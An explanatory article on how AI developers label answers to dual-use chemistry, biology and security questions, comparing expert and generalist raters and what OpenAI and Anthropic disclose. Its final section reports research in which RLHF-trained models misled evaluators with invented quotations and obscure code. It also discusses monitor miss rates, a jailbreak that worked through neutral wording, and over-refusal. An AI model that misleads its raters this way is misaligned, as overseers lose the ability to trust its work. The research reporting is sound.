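# Generalist and expert raters for dual-use questions in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity

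## What a rater has to judge in a dual-use answer

Developers build AI chat assistants in two broad stages. They first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict text. They then adjust the model using the judgements of raters, who are paid to read and compare answers. The raters' choices shape much of the assistant's behaviour, including which questions it declines.

A careful reader can rate answers to most questions without special training. Chemistry, biology and computer security are harder because some questions in these fields serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A hospital pharmacist and a poisoner may both ask how a toxin acts, and a network administrator and an intruder may both ask how a known software flaw works. The rater has to decide whether an answer would meaningfully help someone who intends harm or only repeats what can be found in any library.

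### How a label reaches the assistant

The rater reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. This choice is called a preference label. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the developer turns many such choices into a reward function, then adjusts the assistant so that it is more likely to give the preferred kind of answer and less likely to give the rejected kind. The reward function is usually a separate trained model, the reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number. The developer uses it in place of the raters because they could not read everything the assistant produces during training.

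Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels.

When scores are fitted to pairwise comparisons, only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore show which answer raters prefer, but not whether either one is dangerous. If both are harmless paragraphs on anthrax, the rater still has to choose one, and the other gets the lower score. A developer who wants a line between acceptable and unacceptable answers has to set it another way, such as by offering a refusal as one of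 the two answers or asking for ratings on a fixed scale. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, used a fixed scale to compare two ways of training, with reviewers marking answers from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe).

Labels can come from ordinary annotators, experts, other AI systems or automatic checks, and according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) this choice determines "which distinctions the reward model can learn". If raters cannot tell a working procedure from a broken one, their labels will not reflect the difference, and collecting more labels from similar raters will not fix this.

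### Raters, requests and uplift

A generalist rater is a paid rater whom the developer chose for general skills, such as careful reading, and who has no professional training in the answer's subject. An expert rater, often called a "subject-matter expert", has advanced training or long practice in that subject. Whether a rater is a generalist or an expert depends on the answer's subject, so a virologist is a generalist when rating an answer about software flaws.

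A dual-use request is a question whose answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. Yuan and colleagues place these requests between benign and malicious prompts because the asker's intent is unclear and the harm depends on how much operational detail the answer contains.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an answer than with public sources alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a ratio, dividing the performance of people using the model by that of people using search engines, open documents and ordinary software. A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing. Textbook information, which is correct general knowledge that is easy to find, gives a ratio near 1 because it adds little to anyone's ability to cause harm.

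Vaccaro and colleagues also object to using raters to measure uplift. A rater reads an answer without trying to use it, and may lack knowledge of the field. A rater who labels an answer for uplift is therefore predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Training still needs these predictions, because nobody can run a trial for every answer.

### Four questions

To make this forecast, a rater has to judge whether the answer is correct, whether it is complete enough to act on, whether it adds to what is publicly available, and how serious a harm it serves. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hazardous science questions, scores closely related criteria separately, and its instructions to expert annotators show what each judgement requires.

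To judge correctness, a rater must know how the substance, organism or program behaves, not just the vocabulary. A web search can confirm single facts, such as that a reagent exists or that a flaw affects a certain version of a program, but it seldom confirms that the steps work together. Li and colleagues' annotators were doctoral candidates in the matching fields who could use the scientific literature, patent databases and the web, and checking facts was still the slowest of their five annotation steps. They spent much of that time separating workable harmful knowledge from invented science that reads just like it.

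Completeness is harder to judge, because a rater has to notice what an answer leaves out. The annotators had to write out the plan that an answer would support, in at least 200 words, and then find the places where it would stall. They could search for published procedures to compare with the answer, but those leave things out too. Completeness also depends on the reader, since one sentence of advice may be useless to a beginner but decisive for someone stuck at that step. OpenAI's policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, reasonably counts troubleshooting among the kinds of help that can make an answer unsafe.

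Searching helps a rater most in judging how much of an answer is already public. Li and colleagues grade this on four levels, which are common knowledge, material that is easy to find online, material that would otherwise take a relevant degree and days of effort to obtain, and results that open sources hardly contain. Their automated version divides an answer into at most ten claims and runs up to three searches on each. It rates how easy each claim is to find and, separately, how hard it would be to combine the scattered pieces. A generalist who knows the right search terms can do a fair part of the searching. But claims that can each be found online may add up to a procedure that no public page contains, and only someone who knows the work can tell whether assembling it would take an afternoon or a year.

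Severity is the part of the judgment that depends most on looking things up. Governments and treaty bodies publish lists of controlled chemicals and pathogens, and security organisations publish severity scores for software flaws. Li and colleagues had three language models grade the severity of their questions using such lists and a written scale of intent. On a sample of 360 questions, the models' consensus matched the experts' grade 91% of the time and was never more than one level off on a five-level scale. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because many of the questions were based on the control lists. A real user may ask about an ordinary industrial chemical, or about a step common to many harmless syntheses, and then the rater has nothing to look up.

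### Three answers about one software flaw

Suppose the manager of a small clinic asks an assistant how SQL injection works and whether it could affect the clinic's booking software. SQL injection is an old and thoroughly documented class of flaw in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database treats part of that text as an instruction. Someone trying to steal patient records could ask the same question word for word.

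Suppose the assistant can give three answers. The first explains in general terms why mixing visitors' text with commands is dangerous and how programmers keep the two apart. The second is about the booking software itself and includes a version number, a numbered procedure and a block of code, but the procedure does nothing because it relies on a page that has kept text and commands apart for years. The third identifies a search box in the software where the two really aren't kept apart, the setting that exposes it, and a way to confirm the fault, which no public notice mentions.

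| | General explanation | Detailed but wrong | Specific and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and manner | One page, technical, assured | Two pages, dense, assured | Four sentences, plain, with a "probably" |
| Correct? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Complete enough to act on? | No | Appears so, but no | Yes |
| Adds to public sources? | No | Nothing that works | Yes |
| Harm it could serve | Theft of patient records | Theft of patient records | Theft of patient records |
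| Uplift | Almost none | None | Real |

A rater who goes by appearances will call the wrong answer the most dangerous and may pass the four plain sentences as safe. Severity is the same for all three answers, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. A search will show within minutes that the general explanation is already public, but it cannot separate the other two and may mislead, because invented facts are hard to find in public sources. A rater who checks only whether the material is public will therefore find that the wrong answer contains rare information, though it is rare only because it is invented. Checking what is public is useful only after someone has established whether the answer is correct.

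Some evidence suggests that people judge answers partly by appearance. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 members of the American public, most without expertise in the topics, to estimate how likely an AI's answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the added length did not make the answers more accurate. The questions were exam and trivia items and the models are now old, so the study is better evidence of how people read AI answers in general than of how they judge hazardous ones.

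*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answers to everyday and research questions to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged across the features, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). A sample of the data used to train such reward models may help explain the difference. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had picked that answer 54.4% of the time. People are not simply dazzled by technical language, but a slight preference for it in the labels may be enough for a reward model to treat jargon as a sign of quality.

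Software maintainers have met the same mixture outside the laboratory. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, whose project paid rewards for reports of security flaws until early 2026. According to Hackaday's *The cURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026), he stopped the payments after a run of long, intimidating reports that chatbots had written in seconds, describing vulnerabilities that a knowledgeable developer could see were not real. Better presentation made the problem worse because, as Stenberg explains in ITPro's *Curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, a report that appears to have a point takes longer to research and discard. By June 2026, in a post on his own site, *ignore the slop*, he was calling AI-assisted reports "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". The earlier false reports were also wordy,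 so length did not show whether a report was correct.

### Code, reactions and cultures

Raters in computer security have a great advantage because they can run code. An expert with the right software and an isolated test system can often determine conclusively whether it is correct, but testing takes time. *The PoC Pollution Problem* (2025), by a researcher at the security firm GreyNoise, describes engineers spending hours on test environments for sample code that turns out never to have worked. A failed run is also ambiguous because the fault may be in the code or the test environment. Some cases are easier to judge. *Death by 20k PoCs*, from the security firm VulnCheck, reports that the firm's team most often rejects a public repository because it contains no attack code, and that stylised AI write-ups and placeholders are more common than AI-generated samples.

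A rater judging a chemistry answer has only the text to go on. In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) stress that predictions in chemistry need experimental proof, and they describe two reasons why reading an answer is not enough. Experiments have "hidden variables", such as seasonal changes in laboratory air, which nobody controls and few people write down. Chemists also rely on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that they cannot easily put into words.

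A single wrong condition can make a procedure fail. Li and colleagues altered a critical value, such as a temperature or a concentration, in answers to 200 harmful questions so that the procedures could no longer work. Automated graders that gave a single overall harm score barely changed their scores. These graders were language models, but a human reader who takes in only the gist seems likely to miss such errors too. A chemist who has run similar reactions might catch an altered value that a chemist from another branch would miss.

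Biology has the same difficulty, and testing is slower because a laboratory protocol can take days or weeks. Results also depend on living material and the skill of the person doing the work, and raters cannot safely or lawfully test protocols that use the most worrying organisms. Yuan and colleagues tie biological uplift directly to how actionable and detailed an answer is. That is reasonable when the details are right, but when nobody can run the test, raters end up treating detail as a sign of correctness, and long wrong answers are the hardest to catch. Expert labels therefore mean different things across the three fields, because a security expert can sometimes check an answer, while experts in chemistry and biology mostly estimate from experience.

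### Refusing by topic and refusing by uplift

An assistant can learn to refuse by topic or by uplift. Topic-based refusal means declining because the subject or wording sounds dangerous, whatever the answer would add. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a rule never to answer virology requests. Uplift-based refusal means withholding only the content that would add meaningfully to someone's ability to cause harm. In the clinic's case, an assistant that refuses by topic gives the manager nothing, while one that refuses by uplift gives the general explanation, withholds the particular fault, and perhaps suggests contacting the software's maker. The second response still withholds the fault from the person with the best reason to know about it.

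Topic-based refusal appeals to developers because a rater can apply it from the question alone, quickly and without knowing any chemistry, and two raters will usually agree. To label uplift, a rater has to make all four judgements afresh for every answer. A developer who asks generalists for uplift labels may therefore get labels that reflect only the topic, since that is the part of the problem generalists can judge.

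Judging a request by its wording can cause errors in both directions. Li and colleagues wrote 600 legitimate questions that reuse the alarming words of their hazardous ones, such as a question from an emergency department about isolating and testing a patient after suspected anthrax exposure. Refusing such a question is over-refusal, which means declining a request that the assistant could have answered safely. Neutral wording can also get a hazardous request answered. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, a 2025 OpenAI model trained to refuse according to the apparent intent of the prompt, two requests for the same figures on setting off a firework compound from a distance. It refused the bluntly worded request and answered the neutral one in full, which is part of why OpenAI moved from judging the prompt to judging the output.

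## What laboratories disclose about who labels these answers

When a developer judges answers as well as questions, someone has to decide how much each answer would help. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, often mention biologists, chemists and security specialists in their public documents, but they say much less about who labels the answers that train their assistants. The fullest accounts are in system cards, which developers publish alongside new models to describe tests and safeguards. Job advertisements and news reports add a little.

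### Four jobs for an expert

Experts can do four jobs, two of which involve labelling. They can write the policy or rubric that defines dangerous help, and they can red-team the model before release by trying to get dangerous help out of it. They can also label the examples used to train a safety classifier, a separate model that screens conversations and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Finally, they can give the preference labels that train the assistant itself.

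A company can truthfully say it works with experts whether they write policy, probe the model or label answers, but only labelling applies their judgement to individual training answers. In the clinic's case, a security expert might write a policy that allows general explanations and forbids working faults in named products, but a rater could not tell from the policy which detailed answer works. Probing covers only the conversations that the expert thought to try.

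Labels for a classifier also serve two purposes, because the developer trains it on some examples and tests it on others. Expert labels on the test examples show how often the classifier goes wrong. If generalists labelled the training examples, the classifier will have learned their mistakes, and the expert labels may reveal those mistakes but won't correct them.

### How biologists worked on ChatGPT agent

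ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI could not show that the agent would help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it applied the safeguards it reserves for models that might. The system card describes in unusual detail how OpenAI used biologists.

The biologists' work started with a threat model, an account of who might try to cause harm, which steps would stop them, and where an AI model could help them past those steps. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology helped to write it, and a wider group of reviewers checked it. OpenAI then developed a taxonomy of biological content with three main categories. Weaponisation covers help that has hardly any legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers any "meaningfully uplifting assistance" towards designing, altering, propagating or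 deploying a self-replicating organism, even though a vaccine developer might need the same help. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations, such as permitted textbook information, that would not directly equip anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse every request for weaponisation help and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. It does not say who labelled the training examples, or whether people labelled them.

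OpenAI gives more detail about the two monitors that watch the agent's conversations. A fast classifier first decides only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model works out which category of the taxonomy the response belongs to, which determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI tested the topic classifier against synthetic labels. For the reasoning monitor, biology experts labelled every test example by hand and "cross calibrated" the results. Using experts only for the second monitor makes sense, since only its task requires knowledge of the subject.

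The test examples for the reasoning monitor were deliberately hard. They included borderline dual-use cases and jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The monitor caught 83.8% of the responses that the experts had judged unsafe, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. The other flags fell on responses the experts had judged safe. OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer unsafe responses. Error rates would be different on ordinary traffic, which contains far fewer hard cases.

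Those figures also depend on the experts being right. Alongside the scores, OpenAI doesn't report how many labellers there were or how often they agreed before they calibrated. Elsewhere in the card, it concedes that its policy boundaries may conflict with expert assessments because experts don't fully agree on dual-use technologies. "Cross calibrated" presumably means that the experts compared their labels and settled the differences. If so, the published score is measured against the settled labels even where the experts had disagreed, and a reader can't tell how many examples they disputed.

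In the red teaming, OpenAI asked 16 experienced testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety to submit conversations they believed to be unsafe, and they submitted 110. They also flagged 69 they thought safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious. Only 16 of the 179 had rubric scores above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk, so at least 94 of the 110 conversations the testers had called unsafe scored no higher than those thresholds. The testers were instructed to score as high as they could, which probably made them generous in calling conversations unsafe, and the thresholds may have been strict. Either way, an expert's opinion that an answer is unsafe and the developer's decision to treat it as unsafe are different labels. The 25 reports of over-refusal are also useful, because spotting one requires knowing that the missing answer would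 have been harmless.

OpenAI reused prompts from the PhD testers to check the model's own training. The agent responded safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model. OpenAI does not say who or what decided that a response was safe, so the experts who wrote the difficult questions may not have marked the answers.

OpenAI wrote questions and detailed rubrics on biological threats with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with national-security experience of dangerous agents. A language model graded the answers, and OpenAI checked its agreement with "a trusted biosecurity expert", apparently a single person, whose feedback changed both the rubric and the grader and so affected every later grade.

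OpenAI also used people who had no training in biology, but mostly as test subjects. A vendor supplied contractors with backgrounds in other sciences and engineering, who played novice attackers and answered quizzes with and without the agent's help. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised the card and its outside red teaming for "valuable transparency". That seems fair for the testing, which OpenAI described at length, but the praise doesn't extend to the labels used to train the agent, about which OpenAI published almost nothing.

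### What changed by September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a much more capable model, the first that the company has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The monitors now cover chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. Subject-matter experts in biology and cybersecurity, "as well as internal employees", validated the test examples. Validating a label may mean working it out afresh or just glancing at one that a model proposed and agreeing with it. The 2025 card was clear that biology experts had done the labelling by hand, so the 2026 card discloses less about the labelling, whatever happened in practice.

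The card gives a little more detail about training data. For biology, OpenAI used synthetic examples, examples from real conversations, and semi-synthetic ones developed from threat scenarios. This suggests how expert knowledge can get into training without an expert labelling anything: specialists help to describe a scenario, a model expands it into many requests and answers, and some process, which OpenAI does not describe, decides which answers are acceptable. For cybersecurity, OpenAI built practice environments from traces of real use, and it reports safety on a scale from 0, for conduct "we assessed to be clearly disallowed", to 1. The "we" could refer to security engineers, contractors or a language model with a rubric.

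OpenAI trains the assistant separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" its safeguards, so that a request that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. This works only if the labels are separate too, because if the same raters or grading model misjudged the same kind of answer in both datasets, the assistant and the classifiers would learn the same mistake.

By contrast, OpenAI readily identifies the experts it uses for policy and testing. At a two-day workshop, 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders worked on the threat model for a more dangerous class of system. Four private firms tried to break the safeguards. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's own specialists supervised Astra as it searched for unknown flaws in widely used software. They could check its work but not give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a web browser. The specialists then determined that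 this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed 12 more hours to succeed against the public release. A generalist would have seen a successful attack on a browser and had no reason to ask which version it was.

OpenAI also relies on SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, for external testing. For Astra, SecureBio decided which requests a model should refuse and which it should answer, while a jury of language models judged whether a vague reply counted as a refusal. In an earlier round, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. Specialists can also help make a model more useful. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a research model offered only to vetted organisations, OpenAI worked with industry experts on benchmarks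 in medicinal chemistry, quantitative biology and laboratory protocols.

### Anthropic

Of the work Anthropic has given experts, grading its uplift trials comes closest to a rater's task. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes giving participants up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric and counted the critical failures. They were reading text and estimating how far it would get someone, which is very nearly what an uplift label requires. But they graded plans that people had spent up to two days writing, not single answers from a model, and Anthropic presents the grades as a measure of risk, not as training data.

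The same post describes automated classifiers that block a narrow class of harmful information but does not say who labels their examples. It refers readers to a longer report for details, so the omission is weak evidence about the company's disclosure as a whole. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists expert red teaming alongside the uplift trials. For Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, Anthropic had its "internal policy experts" read transcripts of long conversations and pick out strengths and weaknesses. An expert in policy may have no training in chemistry or biology, so "internal policy experts" and "expert red teaming" do not necessarily refer to the same kind of expertise.

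Classifier labels matter more as laboratories rely more on safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different levels of protection. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A biologist who uses Fable may therefore be denied a legitimate answer because a person or a model misplaced the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests.

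### The specialists whom the companies advertised for

In January 2026, Alex Konrad reported in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Upstarts Media) that Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for people who understood chemical weapons. A BBC report from March, republished by MyJoyOnline, says that Anthropic wanted at least five years' experience in "chemical weapons and/or explosives defence" and knowledge of dirty bombs, and that the company described the post as similar to others it had already created in sensitive areas. OpenAI had a vacancy for a researcher in biological and chemical risks, paying up to $455,000 a year.

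A job-board copy of Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* lists designing evaluations, writing threat models, reviewing users' traffic for policy breaches and responding to urgent cases. A doctorate in chemistry or a related field is preferred. The duty closest to labelling data for a classifier is helping engineers refine "detection systems". The listed duties don't include comparing pairs of answers. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026), relaying the BBC, says the hire will help the company "train" Claude. The advertised duties don't support reading this as rating answers, and in a short news item "train" may cover any work on the model's guardrails.

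The OpenAI vacancy looks less like Anthropic's in its duties than in its headline. A job-board copy of OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, which seems to be the post that the BBC described, lists machine-learning engineering and a "red-teaming mindset" as requirements. The person hired would build evaluations and be responsible for their scientific validity. They would need to understand what the chemists and biologists on the project say, but might not be a chemist or biologist themselves.

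Two other OpenAI posts require deep knowledge of the subject. The *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* must have at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters, and be someone who "can separate legitimate research from content that may enable harm". That describes well the judgement a dual-use label requires, but OpenAI wants it for planning red teaming and reviewing reports from outside researchers who find ways round its safeguards.

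OpenAI's job posting for *Model Policy, Chemical & Biological Risk* shows the clearest connection between a specialist and the training data. The specialist develops taxonomies that "inform model training data, evaluation benchmarks, and safety monitoring systems". The expert therefore influences training through a written document, which other people or models apply to the answers. OpenAI's list of publications for applicants includes one on rule-based rewards, a method in which a language model checks answers against written rules during training. A company could use this method to turn an expert's policy into a very large number of training signals without the expert reading any of the answers.

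Companies have reason to use their experts for policy and red teaming instead of labeling. An expert who spent 20 minutes on each answer would need more than 3,300 hours to label 10,000 of them, which is nearly two years of full-time work. One senior specialist can write a policy for a whole field in that time, or direct a year of red teaming. Specialists' salaries are also too high for a company to pay for routine comparisons.

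By the summer, Anthropic was recruiting more widely. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes several openings for enforcement analysts, including one for radiological and nuclear harms and others for chemicals and explosives. These analysts work to stop users from getting harmful help, and Anthropic told Axios (*Help wanted*, 2026) that they must be able to think like someone trying to avoid detection. In August it advertised for a *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) in Washington. The advertisement for a *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* lists experience building or evaluating classifiers as a preferred skill, along with an understanding of errors in "rare, high-consequence categories". This suggests that some weapons specialists at Anthropic work on classifiers, though it is unclear whether they label examples, write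 the labelling instructions or only study the results.

The absence of labelling from these advertisements is weak evidence that experts don't label. An advertisement shows what a company wanted when it wrote the text, but the company may never fill the post, or the person hired may end up doing other work. Vendors also supply much of the labour for rating, and their jobs would not appear on the developer's careers page. The advertisements are better evidence that labelling is not a main duty of the senior staff they describe, because the companies had good reason to describe those duties accurately.

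### Which jobs the experts get

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write the policy or rubric | Yes: threat models, taxonomies and rubrics | Yes: consultation on threats, and advertised policy posts |
| Probe the model before release | Yes: PhD testers, SecureBio and security specialists | Yes: expert red teaming and graded uplift trials |
| Label data for classifiers | Test examples only; no labellers named for training | Advertised help with detection systems; labellers not named |
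| Give preference labels | No labellers named | No labellers named |

In these documents, both companies name experts for writing policy and for probing models. For classifiers, only OpenAI provides firm evidence of expert involvement, and that evidence concerns the examples it uses to test its monitors. Neither company identifies the raters who supply preference labels in hazardous fields. The reviewers in OpenAI's study of safe-completions compared models after training, so their scores do not show who supplied those labels.

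Laboratories may have innocent reasons for disclosing so little. OpenAI says the safeguards section of the Astra card is a public summary of a fuller internal report and omits details that could help attackers. Describing who labels the data, and with what instructions, might show attackers where the labels are weakest. Companies also treat their training data as a commercial secret. Experts may well do some of the labelling without the companies disclosing it.

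The pattern may not extend to Google, Meta and Amazon either, since they run their own labelling and publish their own documents. Amazon, for example, has used panels of experts to judge its models, which is a form of testing before release.

### The wider workforce of raters

Two press reports about ordinary rating work give some idea of who may be doing the labelling that the system cards leave out. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini could no longer skip questions outside their expertise. They were told to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the expertise they lacked. A rater who knew no cardiology, for example, could no longer leave a cardiology question for someone who did, and the note would help only if somebody used it to discount the score. A preference label doesn't record the rater's doubts, so they are easy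 to lose before the reward model is trained.

In September 2025, according to press reports, Elon Musk's AI company xAI laid off several hundred of the generalist "tutors" who wrote and rated its training examples, and announced a large expansion of its specialist tutors. The company evidently valued subject knowledge more than extra generalist labour. But specialist tutors may spend their time correcting physics solutions or financial models, which doesn't involve judging whether an answer about a pathogen gives uplift.

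The people Anthropic and OpenAI sought in 2026 belong to neither of these workforces. They are salaried staff who set rules, test models and watch for misuse, and they are few compared with the contractors who rate answers in bulk. A company can hire more weapons specialists without changing the mix of people who provide its preference labels.

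## Tests of whether non-specialists can check technical answers

Press reports about ordinary rating work suggest that generalists give some of the preference labels in hazardous fields. If so, the value of those labels depends first on whether an untrained person can tell a correct technical answer from a wrong one. Researchers have tested this mostly with harmless questions, because these can have answer keys for counting raters' mistakes.

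### Expert questions with the web open

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that nobody could find the answers with a simple web search. Other specialists in the same field and skilled people from outside it then tried the questions. The outsiders held PhDs in other sciences, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents that uses the test.

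Non-specialists with unrestricted web access spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Experts who held or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Guessing among four options gives 25%.

The outsiders' 34% includes lucky guesses. If each person either knows the answer or picks at random, the outsiders knew the answer to about 12% of the questions and the experts to about 53%. With only two answers to choose between, as in a preference label, the same people would be right about 56% and 77% of the time. Labels that are right 56% of the time still have some value if the mistakes are random, because a developer who collects enough labels can average the mistakes out. Averaging does not correct mistakes that all lean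 in one direction.

GPQA probably understates how well generalists can check an assistant's everyday answers, many of which contain claims that a search can settle. But its non-specialists were scientists who spent about half an hour on each question, and few rating jobs allow that. The test also differs from rating because each question lists the correct answer, so the reader only has to recognise it, and the options come without the supporting arguments that a chatbot's answer usually includes.

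*USA* attaches the 65% and 34% scores to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, but they can't be the validators' scores on that subset, because a question was included only if both expert validators answered it correctly. The experts were also wrong about roughly one in three questions in their own field, so their labels can't be treated as an answer key. GPQA is nearly obsolete as a test of AI. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared, and the leading models now score well above the human experts.

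### Assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether raters' mistakes tend to favour confident writing. The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, and varied the tone with a hidden instruction. One version told the model to respond cautiously, as if it didn't know the topic, and another told it to respond authoritatively, as if it knew the topic very well.

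Crowd workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, marked each answer for several kinds of error. The researchers told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully marked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. Each group found a factual error in the following share of answers:

| Style of answer | Crowd workers | The researchers |
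|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers under-reported factual errors in every style of answer, and more so when the writing was more confident. They reported about one error for every five the researchers found when the model had no instruction about tone, and about one for every eleven when its answers were assertive. Asking the model for long words and technical terms did not have this effect. This agrees with the earlier finding that jargon alone does not impress people, and it suggests that a confident tone misleads them more than a scholarly one.

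The researchers' column is the weaker half of the table, partly because they knew what they were testing. The 300 answers were also split across five styles (two more styles varied the complexity of the language), or about 60 per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The models date from 2023, and the answers covered everyday subjects.

Low pay per item may explain much of the shortfall. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for each pair of answers, a median of more than £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent under three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. People with that little time will fall back on an overall impression, as workers did in an earlier part of the study. When shown an answer to a different question, they marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless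 of the question.

A separate group of workers gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other error, and much more than a factual error did. A reward model trained on such scores learns to penalize refusals much more heavily than factual errors.

The cautious answers matter most for dual-use questions. Crowd workers found more errors in them than in the ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer. In the clinic's case, a rater could see "probably" in the answer that identified the real fault, decide that the answer was wrong, and so judge it harmless.

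### Answers trained to win approval

Hosking and colleagues changed the tone by instruction, but training on raters' judgements can change it even when nobody asks for it, because the model learns whatever earns a good score. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge answers from a model before and after it goes through this training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training on a reward model fitted to people's judgements.

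Wen and colleagues used two tasks. For reading, evaluators saw a long passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. These 35 evaluators, hired through the freelance site Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem, and could test the program on cases they wrote themselves. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts and dropped careless or inaccurate evaluators after a trial round.

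They trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other from ChatbotArena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. The table's last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
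|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task. In the ChatbotArena case, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as an example. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is higher than the 50% expected from guessing.

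Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out how this happened. Before training, the reading model's arguments often started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which was easy to catch. After training, its arguments were consistent and backed wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. In the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code that evaluators could not follow, so they relied on their own tests. One program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it worked, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

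These students ran the code, but wrong programs passed their checks more often after training, even though computer security was expected to be the easier field for raters because code can be run. Running a program tests only the cases the rater thinks to try, and a rater without experience in the field will think of fewer.

In the programming task, the evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Their error rate rose in 71% to 90% of cases, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people don't account for the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct, and those models misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that training for human approval caused the effect.

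The programming result deserves a little less weight than the reading results because the model's reward came from tests instead of people. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This was a fair substitute, since it matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The models were also small by today's standards.

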